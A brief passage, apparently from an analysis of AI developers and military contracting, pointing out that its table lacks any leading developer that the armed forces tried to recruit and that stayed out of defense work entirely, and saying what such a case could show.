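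The table also includes no leading developer that the armed forces tried to recruit and that stayed out of defense work entirely. That would be the most useful kind of case, because it might show whether refusal requires a particular belief, a lack of need for the money, or just a government that doesn't insist.
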